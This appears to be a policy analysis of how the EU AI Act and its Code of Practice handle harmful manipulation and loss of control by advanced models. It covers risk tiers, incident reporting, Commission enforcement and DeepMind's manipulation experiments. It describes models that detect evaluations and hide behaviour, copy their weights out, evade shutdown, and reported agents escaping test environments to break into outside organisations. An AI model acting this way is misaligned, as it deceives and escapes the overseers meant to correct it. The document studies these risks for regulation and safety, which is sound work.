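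A ban on sales would also come too late for some of the worst cases. A model could copy itself out of a laboratory during training, months before it was due to be sold. Article 2(8) would normally exclude that stage from the Act's ban, but signatories of the Chapter agree to assess and mitigate risks during development.

The ban may cover one possible cause of loss of control. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission says Article 5 may prohibit such a system if significant harm is reasonably likely, even if nobody intended the deception. The other elements of point (a) would still have to be present, so the system would presumably have to mislead someone into a decision, such as approving its release. Point (a) would not cover an agent that openly copied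 itself across the internet.

Article 14, on human oversight, is closer to the Chapter's concern. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

This corresponds to part of the Chapter's definition, which refers to directing, modifying and shutting down a model. The right to disregard an output helps people direct what happens, and the stop button covers shutdown. Article 14 has nothing equivalent on modifying a model, so it does not deal with one that resists retraining. The stop button requirement also rests on the assumption that a properly designed button will work, which might not hold if a model has copied itself elsewhere.

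Article 14 applies to far fewer products than might be needed to address the Chapter's concern. An agent that screens job applicants is normally a high-risk system. If the same model writes and runs software for an advertising company, it may not be part of a high-risk system, even though it has more opportunity there to evade its operators. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, so Article 14 will not apply to any high-risk system before December 2027.

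Article 79 sets out a national procedure for AI systems that present a risk. It could help authorities deal with an agent that proved uncontrollable after release, but it is less useful before then. For the most advanced models, the main protection against loss of control is therefore the general duty that Article 55 places on providers, which the Chapter spells out for signatories.

### Commentators on the overlaps and gaps

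Most legal commentary on the ban compares it with older law rather than with the Code. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concludes that the ban has a high threshold with some highly subjective elements. It adds that data-protection law already requires fairness, and that the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. A platform may therefore break one of these laws with a manipulative design that does too little harm to fall under Article 5. The Forum wants further guidance on how these rules fit together, but thinks that complying with the older laws can help a company show that it respects the ban.

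The European Partnership for Democracy finds that the ban and the Code together leave a gap in protecting elections. It objects to the harm threshold, the Code's vague wording and the Act's category of high-risk election systems. Under Annex III, point 8(b), a system belongs to this category only if it is "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or how people vote. A tool built to persuade voters would qualify, but a general chatbot that a campaign uses for the same purpose might not, because its provider offers it for many other tasks.

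The Chapter fills some of this gap, since a signatory has to assess manipulation whatever its model is for. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but the Article 5 ban and the general duty in Article 55 still apply to them. The European Partnership for Democracy's objection that companies can refuse without consequence is therefore slightly too strong.

The largest remaining gap is propaganda produced cheaply with small, older models, which the Chapter does not cover. Suppose a campaign uses such a model to convince a million people that a vaccine register is a plot, but none of them acts on the belief. Article 5 would not apply either, because no one's behaviour has changed. If some of these people then refuse vaccination and fall ill, the ban could apply, but an authority would have to link the messages to their decisions and to the illness.

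Better guidance could narrow the gap for elections without new legislation. The European Partnership for Democracy complained that the Commission's guidelines did little to clarify significant harm or the causal link. The Commission could help by clarifying whether deceiving people out of their vote can be a significant harm in itself, because a provider and a regulator could reasonably disagree under the current wording.

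## What a signatory must do about a specified risk

A signatory must follow the same procedure for harmful manipulation and loss of control as for any other systemic risk, except that it cannot drop them at the start and must grade them in measurable tiers. It must complete the whole procedure before it places a model on the market, and repeat it if something later undermines its conclusions. Between full runs, it conducts lighter, often automated tests at trigger points it chooses, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation or when the model is opened to new users.

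### What the Chapter fixes and what it leaves open

The table gives the steps in order, following the text in the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the Chapter.

| Step | What is fixed | What the signatory chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Identification (Measure 2.1) | All four specified risks are on the list | Nothing, for these four |
| Risk scenarios (2.2) | Each risk needs them | How many, and in how much detail |
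| Background information (3.1) | A search for evidence that does not come from the model itself | Methods and depth |
| Evaluations (3.2) | State-of-the-art tests, some of them open-ended | Which tests |
| Risk modelling and estimation (3.3, 3.4) | An account of how harm could come about, with its probability and severity | Words, a matrix or numbers |
| Acceptance criteria (4.1) | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and what is acceptable |
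| Decision (4.2) | No going ahead while a risk is unacceptable | How to bring the risk down |
| Safety mitigations (5.1) | Safeguards that withstand deliberate attack | Which safeguards |
| Model Report (7) | Contents and deadlines | Level of detail, in proportion to the risk |
| Monitoring after release (3.5) | Information on the model in use, and access for outside evaluators | Methods and number of evaluators |

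Later steps depend on the scenarios. Under Appendix 3.2, testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the misusers in the scenario. If the only manipulation scenario is a lone troll writing posts, the testers need little more skill than the troll. A scenario in which a state agency retrains the model for propaganda requires much stronger tests. The same appendix also requires testers to give the model the kind of tools and surrounding software it is likely to have in real use. This rule matters more than the first for loss of control, which may involve no misuser.

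The Chapter suggests gathering background information from sources such as incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. It also suggests surveying lay people about a model's effects on vulnerable groups, which is an obvious way to study harmful manipulation.

The signatory has less freedom over the quality of its evaluations. Results must be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Testers must minimise the chance that the model deceives them, and they need enough time and suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluations must also meet the state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice, so a signatory cannot defend a weak persuasion test by saying that competitors use the same one.

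The estimate of the risk can be as loose as a single word, such as "moderate". The tiers leave much less room.

### Why compulsory tiers suit these two risks badly

For a specified risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory may also use propensities, risk estimates or other metrics to define the tiers.

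A signatory must always have defined at least one tier that its models have not reached, so it has to write a new tier when a model reaches the top one. In its Framework, the signatory must outline the safeguards that each tier would require and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

Capability tiers work fairly well for weapons, where the main worry is what a model can help someone do, but less well for manipulation and loss of control, which depend partly on what a model tends to do. Suppose two models are equally good at changing people's minds, but one does it only on request and the other pressures one user in a hundred unprompted. Tiers based on capabilities alone would treat them alike, although the second is more dangerous. Such tiers would also treat two agents alike if both could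 copy themselves to an outside server but only one ever tried.

There is still a good case for starting with capabilities. A model that cannot get past its operator's controls is unlikely to escape them, whatever its tendencies. Capabilities are also easier to demonstrate, because one success is enough, while even a hundred uneventful tests do not prove that a model will never do something. But this reasoning helps only with weaker models, because once a model has the dangerous ability, the signatory has to rely on its tendencies and on safeguards.

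A signatory that adds propensities can combine them with capabilities in two ways. It could place a model in a higher tier if the model can copy itself in half of all trials *or* tries to do so unprompted even once in 10,000 runs. It could also require both. The wording seems to allow either, but requiring both lets a very capable model stay in a lower tier because of its propensity results, which are the hardest to trust because the model may recognise the tests.

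The safety margin should cover some of these errors. It has to allow for weak testing, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that fail, but the Chapter does not specify how large it must be. If a tier begins at a 50% success rate and the model scores 47%, the signatory can hardly treat the model as safely below that tier, because slightly better tools might add three points.

CSET noted in July 2025 that providers set their own level of acceptable risk, but thought that fixing tiers in advance would stop them from adjusting that level before a release. The protection is limited, because a new signatory can wait until two weeks before its first release to confirm its Framework, when it may already have most of its test results. It can also amend the Framework later, although it must explain the change in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

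Some Frameworks also contain marginal-risk clauses, which apply when a provider considers changing its approach to safety because competitors are releasing capable but potentially unsafe models. At a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026, the AI Office stressed that such clauses were for exceptional circumstances and needed safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The warning seems justified, since a limit does little to constrain a provider that can relax it whenever a competitor ignores its own.

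### Deciding, mitigating and reporting

Measure 4.2 applies to development, internal use and release. A signatory that finds an unacceptable risk of loss of control in an unreleased model must therefore add safeguards, assess the risk again and find it acceptable before developing or using the model further. The same applies if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. If the model is already on the market, the signatory may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

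Among the Chapter's examples of safety mitigations, filtering a model's output, training it to refuse certain requests and limiting access to vetted customers all make manipulation harder. The examples more relevant to loss of control are ways to make a model's reasoning readable and defences against a model that undermines its other safeguards. Appendix 4.4, part of the security rules, also treats a model as a possible insider threat and calls for sandboxes, which isolate a model from other computers. A signatory may use a different security measure if it achieves the same objective.

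In the Model Report, the signatory must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which lets officials read some of the conversations behind a persuasion score.

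Signatories submit their Frameworks and Model Reports through EU SEND, a secure channel that the European Commission also uses for incident reports. They may redact a Model Report only where national security law requires it.

After release, signatories choose how to monitor a model, for instance through user feedback, bug bounties or privacy-preserving logs. If they run their own products on the model, they have to monitor it there too. Monitoring after release is especially useful for manipulation, because a user may talk to the same chatbot for months, longer than any test before release is likely to last.

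### Outside evaluators and relief for safer models

In addition to running its own tests, a signatory must have outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company, know the subject and have experience testing models. A signatory may go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then treat their absence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

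A second rule requires the signatory to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable released version of the model, its written reasoning if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing. It can delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, unless an exceptional reason, such as greater systemic risk, requires longer.

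Both rules fall away for a "similarly safe or safer" model, and the signatory makes this comparison separately for each risk. It first needs a safe reference model that it knows well and has no reason to think unsafe. This can be a model that went through the full procedure, or any model that was on the market before the Chapter's publication in July 2025. The new model qualifies if three things hold:

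- The signatory foresees no materially different risk scenario.
- The new model scores no higher on light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The signatory knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory also need not update the Model Report every six months or publish a summary. The signatory must still identify the risks and run the benchmarks. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

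This relief has the same weakness as the tiers. The benchmarks measure capabilities, while a change in propensities counts only if it is "known" or if there are other reasonable grounds for concern. A company might retrain a chatbot to be warmer and accidentally make it more manipulative without changing its benchmark scores. Unless the company looks for this change, it may exempt itself from the outside evaluation that would have found it.

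### A calendar for one release

Suppose a company that has just signed the Code releases its first model with systemic risk on Monday 4 October 2027. The dates below ignore public holidays.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5–30 July 2027 | Public call for outside evaluators, open for 20 business days |
| 23 August–17 September | Evaluations, at the 20 business days that the Chapter considers appropriate for most risks and methods |
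| 20 September | Last day to confirm the Framework, two weeks before release |
| 27 September | Last day to give the AI Office access to a Framework confirmed on 20 September |
| 4 October | Release; the Model Report is due |
| 25 October | Latest date for a delayed Model Report, 15 business days after release |
| 4 April 2028 | First six-monthly update of the Model Report |
| 4 October 2028 | Assessment of whether the Framework is still adequate and the company has followed it |

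The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model meets the conditions for systemic risk, unless an earlier deadline applies.

The company can use the 15-day delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must also submit an interim report without delay that gives its reasons for proceeding and describes any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The 15-day delay applies only to the paperwork, and the company must still finish the assessment before release.

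The six-monthly rule covers only a company's most capable models. The company can skip an update if nothing about the model has changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month. But it must update sooner if, for instance, it gives the model powerful new tools. When it makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the new assessment before the change reaches customers.

### When something goes wrong

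A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report when its model has directly or indirectly led to a serious incident. The time limit depends on the harm and runs from when the signatory knows or strongly suspects that the model was involved. It is presumably counted in calendar days, because the Chapter specifies business days elsewhere but not here.

| Deadline | Harm | Possible manipulation incident | Possible control incident |
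|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Synthetic voice calls trick engineers into wrecking a power station | An agent running a power station ignores its operators and wrecks it |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including escape or theft of weights | A model talks an employee out of a password and attackers get in | A model copies its weights to an outside server |
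| 10 days | A person's death | False medical advice persuades a patient to stop treatment | An agent that nobody can stop disables hospital equipment |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | A mass fraud empties thousands of savings accounts | An agent evades shutdown and destroys a company's records |

Manipulation will probably fall under the 15-day deadline most often, and control incidents under the 5-day one. Some cases that meet the definitions have no deadline. For example, a campaign might change the beliefs of millions without causing any harm listed in the table, or an agent might evade its operators for a day and then do nothing. The second case could still be a near miss, which may oblige the signatory to update its Model Report.

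The signatory must report again at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

Two incidents at OpenAI show how much the duty to report depends on the word "serious". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. But it filed no formal report about an earlier incident at RubyGems, an online software registry, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there in May. OpenAI said it could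 not confirm this, and that the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information.

Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, and said the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Leaving such incidents unreported would be a weakness for loss of control, because a small escape may be the best warning that a larger one could follow.

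### What the Commission can do and has done

The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code, so a signatory that skips its risk scenarios has not broken the law by that alone.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may start with a structured dialogue, and its scientific panel can ask it to request information from a provider. The provider must answer, and remains responsible if its lawyers send incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the Union, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also impose fines.

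The Commission sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, but it is unclear how many had to answer questions about systemic risk. That number may be much smaller, because Mondaq's account links the figure of 30 to a separate set of requests about copyright and training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says providers with systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55.

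The questions on safety cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission had called that meeting specially to discuss loss-of-control incidents and related technical developments. Outside evaluation and monitoring also matter for manipulation, but loss of control has been the more urgent subject.

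Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites an official who said both companies briefed the Commission before their incidents became public. Euronews later reported that the AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests. Constantin relayed this report but noted that her outlet had not verified it.

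The Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, so it is disputed whether it covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt it does, while a Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Both companies' commitments under the Chapter, including the one on incident reports, also cover development. This makes it awkward for them to argue that testing does not concern the AI Office, even if the exemption protects them from a fine.

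By mid-October the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies, some from Chinese companies. On 2 December, Mätzler wrote that he took the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to have their documents ready and either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

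The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Staffing may limit how much it can check. The AI Office had more than 140 employees in June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Chapter's chairs had called for 100 in that unit and 200 in total.

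### Failures that a published report can reveal

Outsiders normally see only a summary, and a signatory may cut details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal trade secrets. A gap in the published version is therefore a reason to ask questions, not proof of a failure. These are the signs to look for:

- The report has long sections on weapons and cyber-attacks but barely mentions manipulation. The signatory may have treated a compulsory risk as optional.
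- A tier begins at "significant" persuasive ability, with no test or score attached. Such a tier is not measurable. CSET wrote in July 2025 that companies had left their thresholds for acceptable risk almost universally undefined.
- The model is already in the highest tier. The signatory has failed to define one that lies ahead.
- The report gives success rates for deception on request but no figure for how often the model deceives unprompted. It has probably measured capability and ignored propensity.
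- All the results come from the version that customers use. The testers may never have tried the model without its safeguards.
- The model behaved perfectly in every control test, and the report does not discuss whether it recognised the tests.
- A score falls just short of a tier, and the report calls the risk acceptable without mentioning a safety margin.
- The argument for release depends on a filter or monitor, but there are no results from attempts to get around it.
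- The report names no outside evaluator and gives no reason, or it claims that the model is similarly safe without naming the reference model.
- The model has gained new tools since the date of the report. The assessment may describe a model that is no longer the one on sale.

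## How harmful manipulation is tested and graded

The Code's signatories were still working out what a realistic case of AI manipulation looks like when their Signatory Taskforce discussed the question at its third meeting, on 27 March 2026, eight months after the Code's publication. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants considered influence through chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content. Companies would build their tests around such scenarios to resemble real use. Research organisations, which CADE does not name, presented ways to forecast and evaluate risks. CADE expected further work on the methods and on how companies would apply them.

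Each of these settings needs its own kind of test. People can ask a chatbot questions and object to its answers, so testers have to study whole conversations. An application adds instructions from another company, which might tell a shopping assistant to push one brand, for example. Testers should therefore find out what the model does when its instructions contain a hidden goal. Mass-produced content involves no conversation, so testers should look at how many convincing versions the model can write and how many readers the sender can reach.

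The taskforce also discussed combining companies' forecasts of when their models will reach higher capability levels. For manipulation, this requires defining the levels first, which has proved difficult.

### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they withstand the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The Code's entry lists persuasion without distinguishing between the two.

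Each experiment followed the same steps:

1. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100.
2. Some then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges. Others, the control group, turned over cards with information on them.
3. Everyone rated their view again.
4. Everyone decided whether to act on that view, first by making a commitment in principle and then by committing money.
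5. The researchers explained the experiment and checked with a compulsory quiz that participants had understood the explanation.

Both the model and the cards favoured one side. The researchers also varied the model's instructions, giving it a hidden goal in both versions. In one, they told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they did not tell it to manipulate anyone, and instructed it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

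The study measured the model's propensity, meaning how often it used manipulative techniques, and its efficacy, meaning how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed compared with the control group. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques when told to, and it could change both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed across the three topics and three countries, so a reassuring result from British participants discussing public policy is weak evidence about health advice in India.

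How often a model used manipulative techniques (propensity) did not consistently predict how successfully it changed people's minds (efficacy). This complicates grading, because a signatory that measures only one cannot infer the other.

This also limits the use of benchmarks, which are much cheaper than experiments with people. DarkBench tests for patterns such as flattery and attempts to keep users talking, while OpenDeception simulates conversations between AI agents. Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their view, and that simulated users are informative only to the extent that they are realistic. This is another reason to doubt the lightweight benchmarks used to qualify models for the Chapter's "similarly safe" relief.

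### What the experiments leave out

The experiments cover some parts of the Code's definition much better than others.

| Part of the definition | What the experiments measured | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion of beliefs | Change in people's views compared with the control group | How much of the change came from manipulation rather than honest argument |
| Distortion of behaviour | Commitments in principle and with money | Decisions with serious consequences |
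| Influence people cannot detect | The effect of a model with a hidden goal | How many participants noticed that it had one |
| Personalised targeting | The effect of a conversation in which the model can respond to each person | What the model could do with personal data collected beforehand |
| Large populations | Effects on paid online participants in three countries | How many people a real campaign would reach |
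| High-stakes decision-makers | Nothing directly | Whether a minister or judge would react in the same way |
| "Significantly enhancing" capabilities | The effect compared with static cards | The effect compared with an older model |

The first gap is hard to close. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately call their measure *persuasive* efficacy, because a person may have responded to both good and manipulative arguments in the same conversation. They also look for links between particular techniques and changes in people's views, but such links are weaker evidence than a separate experiment in which the model may use only honest arguments.

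The last gap matters most legally, because a comparison with cards cannot show that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Even a fairly old chatbot might outperform a set of cards simply because it can answer questions.

Even in the milder version of the experiments, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal. They therefore measured its propensity to manipulate people in pursuit of someone else's aim. This is a realistic test for an application with a commercial purpose, but weaker evidence about a model that adopts such an aim without instructions.

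Participants gave their final view after a single session, so this part of the design does not show whether the change lasted. A change that fades within a week is unlikely to affect an election a month later, so the test could overstate that risk. It could also understate the influence of a companion chatbot, which may build up over many conversations.

Researchers also cannot ethically cause participants significant harm, which limits what experiments can show. Akbulut and colleagues use small changes as a warning sign, arguing that minor harm to individuals may add up to large harm to society. They also write that the AI Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes, which is accurate for the Act's Article 5 ban but less so for the Code, whose entry on harmful manipulation has no separate threshold of harm. A signatory can therefore use evidence of small changes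 to assess its model's capability, but it has to estimate the severity of a real campaign by other means.

### Facts, personal data and larger models

Other experiments suggest that the strongest persuasion may not look much like manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues summarise two studies from 2025. In large experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how rich in facts its answers were. Lin and colleagues found that AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

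This creates a problem for tiers based on persuasion scores. A model that explains a tax reform clearly and with plenty of evidence might score higher than one that frightens people, even though the second is closer to what the Code calls distortion. A high score is still a reason to check how the model obtained it, because its evidence could be selective or wrong, but a signatory should be wary of treating the score itself as a measure of harm.

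The evidence on personalisation is mixed. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. Akbulut and colleagues think the studies may disagree partly because they define and carry out personalisation differently. Personalisation can use data as different as a personality test, a person's name and age, or years of private messages. A signatory therefore cannot rule out personalised targeting from one test with one kind of data. It also should not focus so much on personalisation that it overlooks a model that persuades almost everyone with the same text.

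Hackenburg and colleagues also found that model size was not among the main influences on persuasiveness. This gives non-signatories some evidence for the argument that manipulation is not specific to the most advanced models. The argument has some force for single conversations about politics, but it is weaker for an agent that can research a target, keep up a false identity for weeks and coordinate hundreds of accounts, because these tasks require much more than persuasive writing.

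Akbulut and colleagues cite studies in which AI was more persuasive than political consultants and than human persuaders with a financial incentive to succeed. These comparisons help estimate what a campaign would gain by replacing its staff with a model, but a campaign that already uses last year's model may gain very little from the new one.

### OpenAI's missing tier

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code and its safety framework under a Californian law. It lists all four risks specified in the Code but rewrites the entry on manipulation to cover "the strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples.

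OpenAI's version is more specific about elections than the Code, which the European Partnership for Democracy would presumably welcome. But it leaves out several parts of the Code's definition. It mentions beliefs only indirectly, through campaigns that manipulate public opinion, and it does not mention high-stakes decision-makers or personalised targeting. The examples are not exhaustive, so OpenAI could still count a deception aimed at one minister, but someone working only from this text could easily miss such a case.

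The document defines three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. The highest cyber tier, for instance, includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Manipulation has a heading but no tier. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and writes that the tier, which is still undefined, may change substantially after further research.

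OpenAI also states that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, and that its approach to assessing manipulation is at an early stage. Based on the summary alone, this falls short of the Chapter, which requires both an estimate and measurable tiers for manipulation. The full Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more, but OpenAI would be unlikely to call its approach exploratory in public if it had already finished its tiers.

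When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it sometimes treats the model as though it had. It cannot take this precaution for manipulation, which has no tier and therefore no threshold. The company's general measure of severe harm does not help much either, because it includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and even a successful campaign to swing an election might cause neither.

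Unlike the Code's entry, OpenAI's assessment process as described would also not obviously cover the company's own use of an unreleased model to influence legislators. The process covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally, but those internal cases concern risks from circumventing oversight.

In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on severe risks. OpenAI describes the framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as applying relevant parts of it to specific laws. The Code brought manipulation back into OpenAI's formal risk management, but the framework no longer contained a method for grading it.

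### Google DeepMind's level and METR's blank

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, includes a capability level for harmful manipulation. The company published earlier results from its experiments in a report under that framework and in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro. It is ahead of OpenAI on this risk because it has both a capability level and a way to collect evidence about it.

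Google DeepMind's definitions differ somewhat from the Code's. In a post on its research, Google DeepMind (2026) describes harmful manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities "to trick people into making harmful choices". This excludes cases where someone comes to believe a lie but doesn't act on it. The experiments use a broader definition, recording changes in belief and counting a manipulative attempt as harmful even if it fails. Neither definition requires a large population or an important target, so both cover small-scale manipulation that the Code's entry excludes.

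A single level would also fit the experimental results badly. If a model is more manipulative on one subject or in one country than in another, its grade depends on which result the company uses. The cautious choice is the worst result from any setting in which people are likely to use the model, because an average could hide a serious problem with financial advice behind good results on health.

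Other developers might consult METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a public-domain template with sample text and gaps to fill in. It updates METR's earlier sample to match the final Code, but it is not an official guide to the Code or METR's idea of the best possible framework. In November 2025, METR revised the template and added a stronger warning that METR did not consider it state of the art or sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

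The August 2025 version contains no manipulation tier for developers to copy. METR quotes the Code's entry, notes that a developer should define a measurable tier, and leaves an ellipsis where the tier would go. It offers sample risk scenarios for weapons, cyber-attacks and several ways of losing control, but none for manipulation. The cyber tier, by contrast, is concrete. A model reaches that tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours.

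METR lists safeguards against manipulation. A developer could avoid training or prompting its model to influence users' opinions covertly, publish the instructions it gives the model, monitor conversations and ban manipulative uses. It could also work with companies that build on the model, such as social media platforms, to limit uses that would favour particular political groups. These steps are reasonable at any level of risk, but without a tier nobody can tell when a developer needs stronger ones. METR also suggests two studies of AI persuasion as possible evaluations, and warns generally that benchmark scores do not translate clearly into real-world harm.

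### From a change of opinion to a number of people

This example, which uses invented figures, shows how a signatory might estimate harm from a test result. Suppose that before a referendum on a new airport, the signatory randomly assigns 5,000 people to talk to its model, which has a hidden goal of turning them against the airport, and 5,000 to read a page of information. Afterwards, 46% of the first group and 42% of the second oppose the airport, so the model produced 4 percentage points more opposition than the page did.

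This figure has to be a share of people. An average shift of 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the kind of scale Google DeepMind used, would not do. Everyone might have moved by 4 points without changing sides, or one person in ten might have moved by 40. Only a count of people who changed sides can be multiplied by the size of an audience:

people affected = people reached × share who talk long enough × effect × share of the change that lasts

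The table applies this formula to two scenarios. In the first, a campaign group builds its own small app. In the second, the operator of a popular chatbot secretly gives it the same goal, and two million users ask it about the airport.

| | Campaign app | Popular chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 50,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share who talk as long as in the experiment | 40% | 40% |
| Effect | 4 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
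| Share of the change that lasts until the vote | 50% | 50% |
| **People affected** | **400** | **16,000** |

The model and its test score are the same in both columns, yet the result differs by a factor of 40. Whether this affects the model's tier depends on how the signatory defines its tiers. If the higher tier begins at an effect of 3 percentage points, the model reaches it in both scenarios. If it begins at 10,000 people affected, the model reaches it only with the popular chatbot.

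Statistical error makes the grade even less certain. With 5,000 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 6 points. The estimate for the chatbot therefore ranges from 8,000 to 24,000 people, which spans the boundary between tiers. The Chapter's safety margin is a good reason to choose the higher one.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose an older model raises opposition by 3 points in the same experiment. The new model then adds only 1 point to that, or 4,000 people in the chatbot scenario, and drops back into the lower tier. But an experiment of this size cannot reliably distinguish a 1-point difference from chance. The signatory would need about 20,000 people in each group to reduce the margin of error to roughly 1 point for a single question in a single country.

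Severity also depends on more than the number of people affected. Sixteen thousand votes could decide a close referendum but not a landslide. The formula is almost useless for high-stakes decision-makers, because changing a central banker's mind counts as affecting only one person. A signatory needs a separate test for that scenario, perhaps with trained officials who play the decision-maker over several days.

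### Whether to grade the model at all

OpenAI justifies having no tier by arguing that the best way to address many manipulation risks is through system-level measures, such as monitoring after release, rather than evaluations of the model before release. This argument has some merit. The airport example partly supports it, since three of the four factors depend on how and where people use the model. Google DeepMind's results also support it, because a test in one setting may be a poor guide to another. An influence operation may also consist of thousands of requests that look suspicious only when viewed together.

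But the remaining factor, the effect of a conversation, depends heavily on the model. The provider is well placed to measure it before release, and can do so with the safeguards switched off. If the effect doubles from one version to the next, the number of people affected doubles in every scenario, so the measurement is useful even if the provider has no idea which scenario will occur.

OpenAI also uses model-level grades for risks that have the same difficulty. The damage from a cyber-attack depends on the attacker, the target and the target's defences, which are all outside the model, but OpenAI still defines three cyber tiers by what a model can do. It also monitors misuse after release. Manipulation is harder to measure than hacking, because a hacking test has a clear result and a test of whether someone's opinion changed usually does not. This justifies wider safety margins and rougher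 tiers for manipulation, but not leaving out tiers altogether.

The argument about monitoring also confuses reducing a risk with determining its size. Even if monitoring is the best safeguard, a signatory has to know how large the risk is to decide how good the monitoring must be. Monitoring is least useful when the provider cannot see how people use the model, as with openly released weights. For those models, a test before release may be the provider's only chance to act.

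The AI Office seems to favour using evidence from models' real-world use alongside pre-deployment evaluations. At the taskforce's July 2026 meeting, it discussed how information about real-world use could support risk assessments. According to CADE's summary, such information could "complement pre-deployment evaluations".

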